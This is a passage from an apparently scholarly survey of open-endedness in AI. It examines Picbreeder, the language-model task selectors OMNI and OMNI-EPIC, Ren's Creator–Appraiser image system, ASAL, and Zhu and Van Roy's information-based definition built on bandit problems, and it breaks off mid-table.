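Nobody can apply the ideal observer's standard, because no computer can calculate it. A time limit depends on who sets it. Finding out what is open-ended to people would require setting the limit to match human abilities, and then deciding which people to match.

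## People and language models as the observers who select: Picbreeder and OMNI

We can find out what people consider new and interesting by asking them or, more cheaply, by asking a language model that has learned from what people write. Hughes and colleagues suggest both in an appendix to *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They cite Picbreeder as a precedent for collecting human feedback on artifacts, and *OMNI*, which argues for using language models to judge novelty and learnability.

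Hughes and colleagues mention Picbreeder and OMNI as ways to assess open-endedness, but the observers in both systems also select. Picbreeder users choose which pictures reproduce, and in OMNI a language model's judgement largely determines which tasks an agent practises. In the main text, Hughes and colleagues describe this role too, citing Picbreeder as an example of humans in the loop driving an open-ended system, and OMNI as early evidence that a proxy observer can guide a system on behalf of an external one.

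When the observer also does the selecting, the standard of judgement is also a selection criterion. A person who breeds pictures on Picbreeder therefore can't be the external observer of those pictures, though someone who only browses the gallery can.

### Breeding pictures

A Picbreeder user picks the pictures they like from a set. The program combines and mutates these to make the next set, and the user picks again. Once satisfied, the user publishes a picture, and anyone else can continue breeding from it, which is called branching.

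In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) counted over 7,000 published pictures from more than 140,000 generations, about 20 generations per picture. A person working alone usually tires of this kind of breeding after 10 to 20 generations. Branching lets a line of pictures continue long after its first breeder has lost interest.

Picbreeder also lets people with different tastes branch from the same picture without having to agree, so one can pursue faces and another landscapes. Some earlier systems asked users to vote, and one combined their votes into a single score for an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Secretan and colleagues point out that users' preferences often conflict, so pooling them tends to produce mediocre results.

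Each picture comes from a small network that calculates the brightness of every point from its position:

$$\text{brightness} = \mathrm{CPPN}(x, y, d)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the point's coordinates and $d$ is its distance from the centre. CPPN stands for "compositional pattern-producing network", a network that feeds the results of simple functions into other simple functions. A bell curve, for example, is symmetric, so a network that passes $x$ through one can draw a picture whose left and right halves match. Mutations change connection strengths and sometimes add new parts, so the pictures start simple and can become more elaborate.

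The Skull, one of the best-known results, is a picture that took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, conclude that users picked these ancestors because they liked them, not because they were looking for a skull.

### Setting the pictures as goals

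Woolley and Stanley then tried to breed such pictures on purpose. They chose six black-and-white pictures of varying complexity that users had bred, and made each one the target of an automated search. A program replaced the human user, scoring candidates by how closely they resembled the target and breeding from the best. They used Picbreeder's software and kept its settings wherever possible. Because this software had already produced all six pictures, a failed search would not show that it was unable to produce them.

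The searches failed consistently. They found good likenesses of the simpler pictures, but only with much larger networks than the users had, and they didn't find the more complex pictures.

Woolley and Stanley give two reasons. The first is deception, as in the maze. A crescent looks nothing like a skull, so a search that rewards resemblance discards the crescent and everything that could have evolved from it. Second, such a search accepts any small gain in resemblance, regardless of how the network produces it. The resulting network might draw the two halves of a face separately, whereas a user who chose symmetric images early on would end up with a network that draws both halves at once.

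The experiment is probably the strongest evidence that an observer can steer a search without a fixed goal state. In the maze, critics could call the novelty formula $\rho$ a hidden objective. Picbreeder has no such formula, because people choose the pictures they like. When Woolley and Stanley added a goal state and changed the selection rule to match it, the search stopped producing its earlier pictures.

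### What the failed searches leave open

The comparison is uneven because Woolley and Stanley chose their targets after users had found them. Picbreeder's users never had to produce the Skull, since any picture that somebody liked would have counted as a success. A new group of users starting from nothing would almost certainly not breed the same Skull either. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding resemblance is a bad way to reach a particular picture, but it doesn't show that free browsing is a good way. A fairer test would count how many recognisable objects each method produces in the same number of generations.

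The experiment changed the goal and also replaced the human judge with a program. A person who wanted a skull might see promise in a pale blob with two dark holes, even if the program gave it a low score for resemblance. But according to Woolley and Stanley, experience on the site has shown that trying to breed a flower or a butterfly is futile, while newcomers without a plan often find something appealing within 10 to 30 generations. This evidence is informal, but it suggests that goals hinder the search even when the judge is human.

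Woolley and Stanley accept that some Picbreeder users have goals, and claim only that the community as a whole has none. A user who notices a faint skull in someone else's picture and sharpens it is pursuing a goal for a few generations, after which another user may evolve the picture toward something different. Picbreeder's success may depend on many short-lived, conflicting goals. If so, a single user with one steady taste might do much worse, but the experiment didn't test that.

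The selections reflected the tastes of a fairly small group. By 2011 the site had received almost 90,000 visits, but Secretan and colleagues say most visitors showed little interest in breeding anything. In his slides *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley later reported over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 pictures after seven years.

All the users worked with the same image encoding. Secretan and colleagues left out the ready-made blurs and gradients that some other art programs include because they wanted an encoding without a built-in aesthetic bias. But Woolley and Stanley write that the extra input $d$, which makes circular patterns easy to draw, "provides a bias towards appealing images". So the designers did put some of their own judgement into the system. Woolley and Stanley used the same encoding in their searches, so their experiment can't show how much the encoding contributed to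 the users' success.

### A language model chooses the tasks

Picbreeder needs a person to make every selection, which is far too slow for training an agent over millions of steps. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune use a language model to select instead. Lehman and Stanley invented novelty search, and Stanley also worked on Picbreeder.

OMNI aims to solve the problem that a rich world contains endless tasks that an agent could learn but that nobody would want it to. A household robot could spend forever putting the cutlery in slightly different arrangements. Measures of learning progress don't prevent this, because the robot does improve at each new arrangement.

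OMNI first measures learning progress, the quantity that also guides practice in *MAGELLAN*. It tests the agent regularly and keeps two running averages of its success on each task $i$, a recent one $p_i$ and a slower one $\bar p_i$. The learning progress is

$$\mathrm{LP}_i = |f(p_i) - f(\bar p_i)|,$$

where the function $f$ magnifies changes at low success rates, so that the agent's first few successes on a hard task count for a lot. Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, a task that the agent is forgetting also gets attention. Tasks with more learning progress receive a higher sampling rate $r_i$.

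The language model then receives a description of the environment, a list of tasks that the agent already does well, and some examples of how to choose. The instructions tell it that the aim is to learn "as many interestingly different skills as possible". It labels the other tasks as interesting or boring, and OMNI multiplies the rate of every boring task by 0.001. The chance of practising task $i$ is therefore

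$$P_i = \frac{m_i r_i}{\sum_j m_j r_j}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model calls } i \text{ interesting} \\ 0.001 & \text{if it calls } i \text{ boring.} \end{cases}$$

For example, suppose the agent can practise collecting any number of pieces of wood from one to ten, and is making equal progress on all ten tasks. Learning progress alone gives each task a 10% chance of being chosen. If the model labels the last nine boring, the first task's chance rises to $1/1.009$, or about 99%. These nine tasks are a form of counting, which Sigaud and colleagues could exclude only by appealing to an observer who finds it dull, and OMNI uses the model as that observer.

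### What the agents learned

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three simulated worlds. The first, Crafter, is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers treated 15 of its tasks as interesting, then added 90 boring tasks, which were numerical repeats like those in the example, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The second, BabyAI, is a small grid of rooms where an agent follows up to five instructions in a row, such as going to a ball and then opening a door. The third, AI2-THOR, is a realistic three-dimensional kitchen with no limit on the number of possible tasks.

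The OMNI paper compares OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with choosing them by learning progress alone. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in the first two worlds, or more than 60% of the time in the kitchen. The table gives the median over ten runs.

| Tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring | 4 | 55 | 82 |
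| Crafter, interesting only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, agents trained with OMNI learned more of the boring tasks too, though they rarely practised them. This makes sense if collecting six pieces of wood takes much the same skill as collecting one.

In Crafter and BabyAI, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with an idealised judge they had designed, and the agents did about as well. In other versions of Crafter, the boring tasks were combinations of two interesting tasks or rewordings, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". OMNI still beat both baselines. But the researchers had decided what counted as boring and chose cases on which most people would agree. The results show that a language model can recognise a repeat, but they don't show whether it can judge an unfamiliar task on which people's opinions differ.

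The kitchen results are harder to interpret. Because nobody can list all the tasks, OMNI used GPT-4 to propose them, such as picking up a knife or slicing a potato. The baselines drew on randomly generated tasks, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink while the bread is sliced. Zhang and colleagues say most of these were too difficult. OMNI's advantage may therefore come mainly from easier tasks, whether or not they were more interesting.

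### Writing the world as well as the task

Like earlier systems, OMNI could only give an agent tasks that an existing world allowed. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit by having a language model write the code for both the world and the rule for rewarding the agent.

OMNI-EPIC starts each round from an archive of tasks it has already tried. It picks one at random, finds the most similar others, and asks a language model to describe a new task that is interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. It then makes a second request for code that implements the description. Another model compares the new task with the closest tasks in the archive, and OMNI-EPIC discards the new task if the model judges it uninteresting.

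If the task survives, a simulated robot tries to learn it. Each task gets its own agent, which starts with the skills of an agent that has learned a similar task. Code checks whether the robot has succeeded. If it fails, the language model can change the task and let the robot try again, up to a fixed number of times. OMNI-EPIC then records the task in the archive as a success or a failure, and both kinds influence later proposals.

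In one run, the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, so the model proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too. When the robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, the model left the box out of later platform tasks.

In principle, code can describe any world that a computer can simulate. Faldor and colleagues call the ability to generate every possible learning environment "Darwin Completeness", and acknowledge that their system doesn't have it yet, because all its worlds run in one physics simulator. They also recognise that a search through every possible environment could produce trivial or redundant tasks forever. The fewer limits the domain has, the more the system depends on its judge to exclude such tasks. This partly supports the fixed-objective objection, since part of the standard has moved from the domain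 to the judge.

### Whether the judge can be exploited too

Zhang and colleagues chose a language model because hand-made measures of interest run into Goodhart's law. Such measures reduce interest to a short formula, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of what people write about what interests or bores them.

A richer standard is harder to satisfy by accident, but a search can still exploit it. Zhang and colleagues expect this, writing that "any model will have pathologies uncovered" once a search optimises against it. If a task generator were trained to score highly with the judge, the judge might stop being a good guide to what is interesting. Zhang and colleagues propose updating the judge regularly with ratings from people, an approach they call open-endedness with human feedback.

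Neither OMNI nor OMNI-EPIC puts its judge under much pressure of this kind. In Crafter, the model sorts a list that the researchers wrote, and the list isn't adjusted to gain the model's approval. OMNI-EPIC generates new tasks, but it doesn't train the generator on the judge's verdicts. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, the second judge rejected only one task, while the robot trained on 22. The lack of obvious exploitation in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that language models are hard to exploit. A more recent system provides a harder test because it optimises an observer's learning directly.

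### One model and many tastes

Even without exploitation, a model may represent people badly, because people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with prompts that have many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human judgements for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared the ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models (which developers use to train chatbots) and four language models set up as judges.

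The models' scores matched the average human rating less closely when answers were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed strongly. Both conditions matter for OMNI because an open-ended system soon runs out of easy cases like "collect seven wood".

But part of the drop would occur with any judge. If a model's score equals the average human rating plus an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the ratings also have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between scores and ratings is 0.71. Among answers of similar quality, the ratings might have a standard deviation of only 0.5, which would lower the correlation to 0.45 even though the model is just as accurate. When raters disagree, their average is also a less reliable guide to what people in general think. This difficulty remains even though Jiang and colleagues got consistent results with other ways of selecting the answers.

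A more basic problem is that an average may not describe any individual rater. If half the raters give an answer 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, a model that predicts 3 matches the average exactly but is off by 2 for every rater. Picbreeder doesn't need an average because each half can follow its own branch. OMNI's model produces one judgment for everybody, so in this respect it is more like the earlier voting systems than like Picbreeder.

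Using several models may not bring back the variety. When Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time, most of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Across 100 questions, the average similarity between different models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions.

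These results concern answers to chat questions, so they may not apply to tasks for robots. Jiang and colleagues asked each question afresh, whereas OMNI-EPIC prompts the model with some earlier tasks and a request for something different. That should reduce repetition, though it may not widen the range of things the model rates as interesting. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may match people better. OMNI's experiments used even older models, GPT-3 and GPT-4.

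### When the selector also keeps the score

To measure progress, Faldor and colleagues count the tasks that meet three conditions. The task must have been neither too easy nor too hard when the system created it, the system must eventually solve it, and a language model must classify it as interesting compared with the tasks already solved. OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher on this count than a version without the archive and a version that neither asked for interesting tasks nor checked for them. The count kept rising for as long as their resources let them run the system, and they call this a new high point for the field.

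The third condition makes the comparison with the second version partly circular. OMNI-EPIC prompts a model for interesting tasks, discards those that a model rates as uninteresting, and is then credited for tasks that a model rates as interesting.

Suppose that a judge approves 60% of all tasks, always gives the same verdict on the same task, and gives verdicts unrelated to anything people care about. One system solves 100 tasks without consulting the judge and scores about 60. Another consults the judge first, solves 100 approved tasks, and scores 100. The second system appears far better, even though people would find the two sets of tasks equally interesting. Real language models' judgments do partly match people's, so the actual result is worth more than this, but we can't tell from the count how much more.

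Another of their measures avoids the problem because no model has to call the tasks interesting. A program places each task on a two-dimensional map according to the content of its description and code, and counts how many squares of the map the tasks occupy. OMNI-EPIC filled significantly more squares than either of the other versions. This is better evidence of variety, but it measures only how widely the tasks spread, and widely spread dull tasks would also fill many squares. These runs also left out the robot's training, on the assumption that it could learn every task.

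Faldor and colleagues asked fifty participants to judge whether the robot had completed its tasks, and their judgments agreed with the automatic check 72.7% of the time. This gives some support to the second condition but doesn't address the third. Asking the same participants which tasks they found interesting would have brought back an external observer. Asking a different language model instead would help less, if models resemble one another as closely as Jiang and colleagues found.

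### The standards that steer each system

Nobody fixed Picbreeder's standard of taste beforehand. Its designers chose the encoding and the rules of the site, but users brought their own preferences, could change their minds, and didn't have to explain their choices. Those choices steer the system completely, because only the pictures that users select have descendants. The encoding also limits what appears by making some patterns much easier to draw than others. The critics are therefore right that Picbreeder has selection criteria, but there are many of them, each belonging to whoever is breeding at the time, and the site as a whole has no goal state.

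OMNI fixes the language model and its instructions before training starts. Judgments of which tasks are interesting still change as the agent learns, because the model's input includes what the agent can already do. OMNI can still select a task that the model labels boring, but that task becomes a thousand times less likely relative to the others. OMNI-EPIC discards such tasks altogether. It is also limited to tasks that its language model proposes and its simulator can run.

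Zhang and colleagues describe OMNI's standard as human. More precisely, it comes from the people who wrote the model's training text, the company that trained the model and the researchers who wrote the instructions. None of them chooses the tasks directly, and a person who finds the results dull can't tell the system unless someone adds a way to give feedback.

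## Optimising for what one model finds new and learnable: the Creator–Appraiser pair, 2026

*Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (Ren, 2026) optimises for an observer's response much more strongly than OMNI does. One program, the Creator, makes an image, and another, the Appraiser, studies it briefly. The Creator then changes the image in whatever way would have let the Appraiser learn more from it.

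Under Ren's definition, an image is creative for an observer who cannot predict it at first but can after a little learning. The idea comes from *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), which attributes interest to an observer's growing ability to predict or compress data.

### One round of the algorithm

The Appraiser is a neural network with two groups of weights. The slow weights $\theta$ hold what it learned before the experiment and never change. The fast weights $\phi$ start at a fixed value $\phi_0$ and adapt to each image. The Appraiser's loss on an image $c$ is $\mathcal{L}(\phi, \theta; c)$.

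The Creator turns an adjustable input $\xi$ into an image $c$. The Appraiser then takes $T$ small steps, each of which lowers its loss on this one image:

$$\phi_{k} = \phi_{k-1} - \alpha \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}(\phi_{k-1}, \theta; c).$$

The reward is the total drop in the loss, and the Creator moves its input in the direction that raises the reward fastest:

$$R = \mathcal{L}(\phi_0, \theta; c) - \mathcal{L}(\phi_T, \theta; c), \qquad \xi \leftarrow \xi + \eta \nabla_\xi R.$$

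$\alpha$ and $\eta$ set the step sizes, and Ren calls $\eta$ the guidance scale. Each of the Appraiser's learning steps is an ordinary calculation, so the program can work backwards through them to find how a small change to the image would have altered its progress. Before the next round, the program resets the fast weights to $\phi_0$.

In Hughes and colleagues' 2024 definition, the observer studies earlier artifacts and then predicts one it has not seen, whereas the Appraiser is tested on the same image it learns from. Ren accordingly uses "learning" and "memorization" interchangeably. A stranger's telephone number is also unfamiliar and easy to memorise, but knowing it doesn't help you predict anyone else's. A high reward therefore shows that the Appraiser can memorise the image, which is weaker than showing that the image is learnable in the 2024 sense.

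### Why the reward needs gates

Ren found that using the plain drop in loss as the reward favours noisy images too much, because an image with a large initial loss has more room for its loss to fall. A toy Appraiser, which is not Ren's, shows the problem. Suppose the image is a list of numbers $x$, the fast weights are a guess $\phi$ that starts at zero, and the loss is the squared distance $|x - \phi|^2$. One learning step with $\alpha = 1/4$ moves the guess halfway to $x$. The loss falls from $|x|^2$ to $|x|^2/4$, so the reward is $\tfrac{3}{4}|x|^2$, and the Creator can raise it without limit by making the numbers in the image larger in magnitude.

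In the first experiment, Ren therefore multiplies the improvement by two gates. With $L_0$ for the initial loss and $L_T$ for the loss after learning, the shaped reward is

$$R = (L_0 - L_T)\cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{(L_0-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{L_T}{\tau}\right).$$

The middle factor, the complexity gate, is largest when the initial loss equals $\mu$ and shrinks as the loss moves above or below it. The last factor, the success gate, shrinks if the Appraiser's loss is still large after learning. Ren sets $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\tau$ by hand, so the standard includes a person's decision about how unfamiliar a good image should be.

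The gates stop the toy Creator from moving its images ever further from the starting guess. With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = 1/4$, the reward is highest when $|x|^2 = 1$. If each image is just two numbers, the best images form a circle of radius 1 around the starting guess, all equally good. Raising $\mu$ to 2 increases the radius to about 1.27.

### Digits, letters and noise

Ren first used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The Appraiser has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder, already trained to classify digits and now frozen, reduces each image to 512 numbers. The decoder learns to redraw the image from those numbers. The Creator is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. It was already trained to draw digits, and its weights are also frozen, so the reward can only slightly adjust the half-finished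 image at each step.

Before using the Creator, Ren tested the reward on ready-made images: ordinary digits, Greek and Korean characters, pure noise, and digits blended with 30%, 50% or 70% noise. The blends are the most useful comparison because they have about the same initial loss as the Greek and Korean characters but no coherent structure.

The improvement term separates the blends from the characters, because the loss falls much further on a Korean character than on a noisy digit. The complexity gate cannot separate them because it depends only on the initial loss.

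This comparison shows which part of the formula produces the result, but it doesn't show that the formula is right. As a control, Ren divided the improvement by the initial loss. This ranked familiar images highest, which Ren describes as inverting "the desired ranking". So Ren had a view of which images should rank highest, independent of the Appraiser's calculations.

The Appraiser seems to learn more about shapes than texture. It earned most of the usual reward when only the decoder's first layer could adapt, and almost none when only the last layer could.

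Ren then compared the Creator with simpler ways of producing unusual images. Adding random noise at each step changed very little, because the diffusion model removed it. Pushing images away from typical digits made them unfamiliar, but the Appraiser could hardly learn them, and they looked broken. The Creator's images were both unfamiliar and learnable, and they look like letters from an invented alphabet, with coherent strokes of even thickness.

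The numerical comparison favours Ren's method because it uses the Appraiser's own losses, which only that method was designed to improve. The images' appearance is better evidence that the method finds structure and not just a high score.

There are also signs of Goodhart's law. The Creator's images earned a significantly higher reward than the Korean characters, which had scored best among the ready-made images, but it would be odd to conclude that they are better characters. As the guidance scale rises, the Appraiser's final loss keeps falling, so by that measure the images become more learnable. Yet Ren describes the images at the largest scales as busier and "less aesthetically restrained".

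### Photographs of daisies

For natural images, Ren's Creator was Stable Diffusion, which generates images from a written prompt. The adjustable input is now the list of numbers that encodes the prompt. The prompt may be "a photo of a daisy", but the numbers can move away from the original encoding while the image is being generated.

The Appraiser is CLIP, a network that represents pictures and captions in the same space, so that a picture lies near a caption that fits it. CLIP stays frozen, but a small adapter can alter where it puts the caption. The reward is the gain in similarity between picture and caption after a few learning steps:

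$$R = \mathrm{sim}_T - \mathrm{sim}_0.$$

Ren uses no gates here. The adapter's rank, a number that limits how much the adapter can change, keeps it from simply memorising any picture. Even so, the formula favours pictures that fit the prompt badly at first, because a good initial fit leaves less room for improvement. Ren's hand-picked results include a lion in the form of autumn leaves and a cheeseburger that is also a sunset landscape.

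Ren tested the method on 20 prompts. A separate vision-language model judged whether each image showed what the prompt asked for. For each image that passed, another network measured its distance to the nearest of 1,000 ordinary Stable Diffusion images for the same prompt. The distances and gains in the table are medians over the prompts.

| Method | Recognisable images | Distance from ordinary images | Gain in similarity |
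|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Stable Diffusion | 96% | 0.11 | – |
| Weak prompt guidance | 64% | 0.47 | – |
| Creator–Appraiser, rank 4 | 62% | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ProCreate, medium strength | 28% | 0.58 | – |
| Creator–Appraiser, rank 8 | 27% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Creator–Appraiser, rank 16 | 14% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Creator–Appraiser, rank 32 | 7% | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher shares of recognisable images, about 65% at rank 4 and 12% at rank 32, but the pattern is the same. The reward triples as the rank rises, while the Creator mostly stops drawing what the prompt asked for. At rank 32, two of the prompts produced no recognisable images. Rewards at different ranks aren't strictly comparable because they come from different Appraisers, but choosing the rank by reward alone would mean choosing the one whose images match the prompt least often.

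Two simpler methods do at least as well as the Creator by these numbers. One is weak guidance, which means turning down the setting that controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. The other is ProCreate, an earlier method Ren also worked on, which pushes images away from existing ones. At a similar rate of recognisable images, both produce images farther from ordinary ones than the Creator does. Ren, who invented the Creator, therefore argues for it on how the pictures look. By Ren's account, which may well be accurate, weak guidance made blurry, washed-out pictures and ProCreate often made flat graphic shapes, while the Creator's pictures varied in colour, texture and composition.

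The method is faster than drawing many ordinary images and keeping the oddest. The oddest of 1,000 ordinary images lay at a median distance of 0.52, about the same as a typical recognisable image at rank 8. Drawing 1,000 images takes about 14 minutes at Ren's speed of 0.86 seconds per image. The Creator takes 7.7 seconds per image at rank 8, or roughly half a minute for each recognisable one.

### Many winning images, one fixed reward

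Ren writes that what counts as creative is relative to the observer. The Appraiser's prior knowledge and loss determine how much reward an image earns, which favours the objection that the system has a fixed objective. But Ren also notes that high-reward images are not unique, and expects the Creator to explore many paths instead of settling on a single best image. This favours the reply that the search has no goal state. The experiments give that reply some support, since the Creator's images vary about 3.7 times as widely as ordinary ones.

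The objection is unusually strong here because the reset always returns the Appraiser to the same weights, so for a given prompt the reward is a fixed function of the image. An image that scores 0.4 today will score 0.4 tomorrow, even if the Creator has made it a thousand times in between. In novelty search the growing archive keeps changing the scores, but Ren's reward is always highest in the same area of the search space, which in the toy example is the circle. The circle can be a target even though it contains infinitely many images, just as Lehman and Stanley's maze had a goal even though many different neural networks could drive a robot to the end of it.

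The reply still has some force, because nobody could have drawn the winning images in advance or requested a particular subject, such as a cheeseburger at sunset. But the same is true of many ordinary optimisation problems, where people know what a good answer must do but not what it looks like.

Because of the reset, the pair also makes one-off creations rather than an endless series. Separate runs with the same prompt are independent draws from one distribution, so they fail the 2024 definition's novelty condition for the same reason that a television showing uniform noise does.

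An Appraiser that kept its fast weights would have little left to learn from a repeated image, so the Creator would have to make different ones. Ren names the lack of memory as a limitation, and suggests that an observer with a longer memory could find an image learnable because it had recently seen related ones. If that memory were still small, the observer could forget early images and reward them again.

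Ren also concedes that the method deals only with how things look, not with what they are good for. Ren considers the criterion plausibly necessary, but not sufficient, for what people call creativity.

### An observer that remembers but never learns

ASAL, the method for finding simulated worlds in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, has an observer with the opposite strengths. This observer, also CLIP in the main experiments, never learns, but its score takes earlier images into account, so a world scores as less novel when it repeats itself.

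The researchers tested this score on a family of worlds that includes the Game of Life. Each cell of a square grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. A rule sets the next state for each of 18 situations (two states times nine possible counts), so there are $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ rules. The researchers ran every rule from 256 random starting grids for 2,048 steps and scored 32 moments of each run.

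The highest-ranked worlds had patterns that neither settled down nor exploded. The Game of Life, which is famous for its variety, ranked in the top 5%. That is reassuring, but it is only one case, and the top 5% includes about 13,000 rules.

A frozen observer also limits novelty. The score compares images by their directions in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, and only a finite number of directions can all differ from one another by more than a given angle. Wiegand's argument about full archives then applies. If each new image has to differ from all earlier ones by some minimum amount, no world can stay novel to CLIP forever. ASAL scores only a short run, so a world can score well without coming near this limit.

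The score also does not test whether anyone could learn from a world. A slideshow of unrelated photographs would score very well. The researchers left one especially flexible kind of world out of this search because they suspected it might not yield meaningful structure. Their choice of worlds thus partly substituted for a learnability condition.

Someone with other interests would rank the same worlds differently. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) compares ASAL's scores with a census of which of the 262,144 rules support self-copying patterns, and reports a correlation of −0.002. Many of these patterns look repetitive, so they score low on visual novelty, though a biologist might consider copying the most interesting thing that could happen in such a world.

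In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a search of this kind going by giving it new goals. A person supplies the first prompt, such as "a caterpillar", and the program searches for a world that matches it. A second model then receives a video of the result and proposes the next prompt.

When the search pursued only the newest prompt, the novelty score rose by an average of 0.009 from the first world to the last, where typical scores were about 0.05. When each world had to match all the prompts so far, the average rise was 0.002, too small to distinguish from no change. In one of these runs, which began with "a flower", the second model repeated the word "fragment" in its last four proposals.

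*TerraLingua* (2026) objects that using prompted foundation models to drive novelty embeds "an explicit agenda" instead of letting novelty emerge on its own. This objection applies to Baid and colleagues' method, in which every prompt is a goal state, though a short-lived one. It applies less clearly to the ranking of the 262,144 rules, because nobody specified what those worlds should become.

### Whose eyes these are

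Both observers are fixed before the search begins, although in ASAL an image's value still depends on what the same world has already shown. Ren's standard steers the Creator while it draws, whereas a Picbreeder user can only choose among finished pictures. ASAL's score affects which worlds people look at, but not how each world runs.

Neither standard makes an image impossible. The frozen generator limits Ren's Creator more firmly, since the generator can draw only what its weights allow. In ASAL, the rule of each world sets the firmer limit.

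The MNIST Appraiser was trained only on digits, so Korean letters count as unfamiliar to it even though Korean readers know them well. CLIP was trained on pictures and captions from the internet, and ASAL treats it as a proxy for how people see. Ren added two preferences that came from neither source, the right amount of unfamiliarity for the MNIST images and the rank of the adapter for the photographs. A visitor who disliked the daisies could change the results only by persuading Ren to change these settings.

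## A definition that puts the reward back: Zhu and Van Roy, 2026

Ren's Creator could keep making unfamiliar but learnable pictures forever without getting better at drawing a daisy. In a June 2026 paper with Wanqiao Xu, Zhu and Van Roy argue more generally that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without acquiring any information that improves its performance. This seems to be the most direct published challenge to the observer-relative definitions, although they present their own definition as a further step in the same line of work. Their definition has no observer, and whether an environment is open-ended depends on how much an agent has to learn to keep earning more reward.

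Zhu and Van Roy state the objection in their introduction without a proof or an example, but the two-position switch discussed earlier provides an example. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers according to the switch's position, ignoring the levers' rewards. For an observer who knows how often the switch flips, the agent's policies satisfy the 2024 formula forever, yet its average reward never rises. Zhu and Van Roy also describe both earlier definitions as requiring novelty and learnability, though Sigaud and colleagues require only novelty.

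Hughes and colleagues could answer that they were not trying to measure performance. But they write that novelty ensures "information gain" and that learnability makes it meaningful to the observer. Zhu and Van Roy want to separate information in general from information that helps an agent earn more reward.

### Choosing among slot machines

They work with bandit problems, among the simplest settings for learning by trial and error, named after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines, doesn't know which pays best, and pulls one arm per round. Pulling an unfamiliar arm is exploration, and pulling the arm that seems best so far is exploitation. The gambler's choices don't change the machines, whereas every move in chess changes the position.

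In round $t$ the agent picks an action $A_t$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ and receives the reward

$$R_{t+1} = r_\theta(A_t, W_{t+1}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, such as each machine's average payout, and $W_{t+1}$ is random noise. A probability distribution over $\theta$ describes the designer's uncertainty before play begins.

In most bandit problems, exploration eventually stops being worthwhile. Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024) had already described an exception in *Exploration Unbound*, where a teacher pays a student to recite the digits of π, pays more for longer sequences and charges for any mistake. They analysed a similar game with a secret sequence of whole numbers. In one version, reciting the first $k$ numbers correctly earns $2^k$ dollars and a mistake costs half that. They proved that neither a student who explores in every round nor one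 who stops exploring does as well as possible. For this version, they conjecture that the best student explores about half the time over a long horizon.

### The information a reward requires

Zhu and Van Roy's definition requires more than ever-rising reward. If an agent can name any whole number and receive that many dollars, it can earn more every day by counting, without learning anything. They therefore measure how much an agent has to know to earn a given amount.

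Their measure uses mutual information, written $\mathbb{I}(\theta; A)$, which is how much the action $A$ would tell somebody about $\theta$. It is zero for an action chosen in complete ignorance of the environment. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward $\rho$ is

$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta; A),$$

where $\bar r_\theta(a)$ is the average reward of action $a$. The formula covers every way of choosing an action that earns at least $\rho$ on average, including ways that no real agent could carry out, and finds the least information that any of them needs. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits, and all logarithms in this section are natural ones.

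For example, suppose one of two machines pays 1 and the other pays nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. A random guess earns 0.5 on average, so $B_{0.5} = 0$. Earning 1 every time takes $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, of information, and picking the right machine three times out of four takes 0.13 nats. If both payouts were a million times larger, the same amounts of information would yield a million times the reward.

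Write $\rho_1, \rho_2, \ldots$ for the rewards that an agent can expect in successive rounds. Each of them has a bit-equivalent, and the average over the first $T$ rounds is

$$\frac{B_{\rho_1} + B_{\rho_2} + \cdots + B_{\rho_T}}{T}.$$

An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to $T$. The counting game is not open-ended by this definition because every reward has a bit-equivalent of zero.

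### Why the standard problems fail

An agent's actions can't reflect more about the environment than the agent has observed. The average bit-equivalent therefore never exceeds the total information the agent has gathered. Zhu and Van Roy use this fact, along with direct limits on the number of useful choices, to show that four standard kinds of bandit are not open-ended.

| Kind of bandit | Upper limit on the average bit-equivalent after $T$ rounds |
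|---|---|
| Finite number of arms | $\log \lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert$ |
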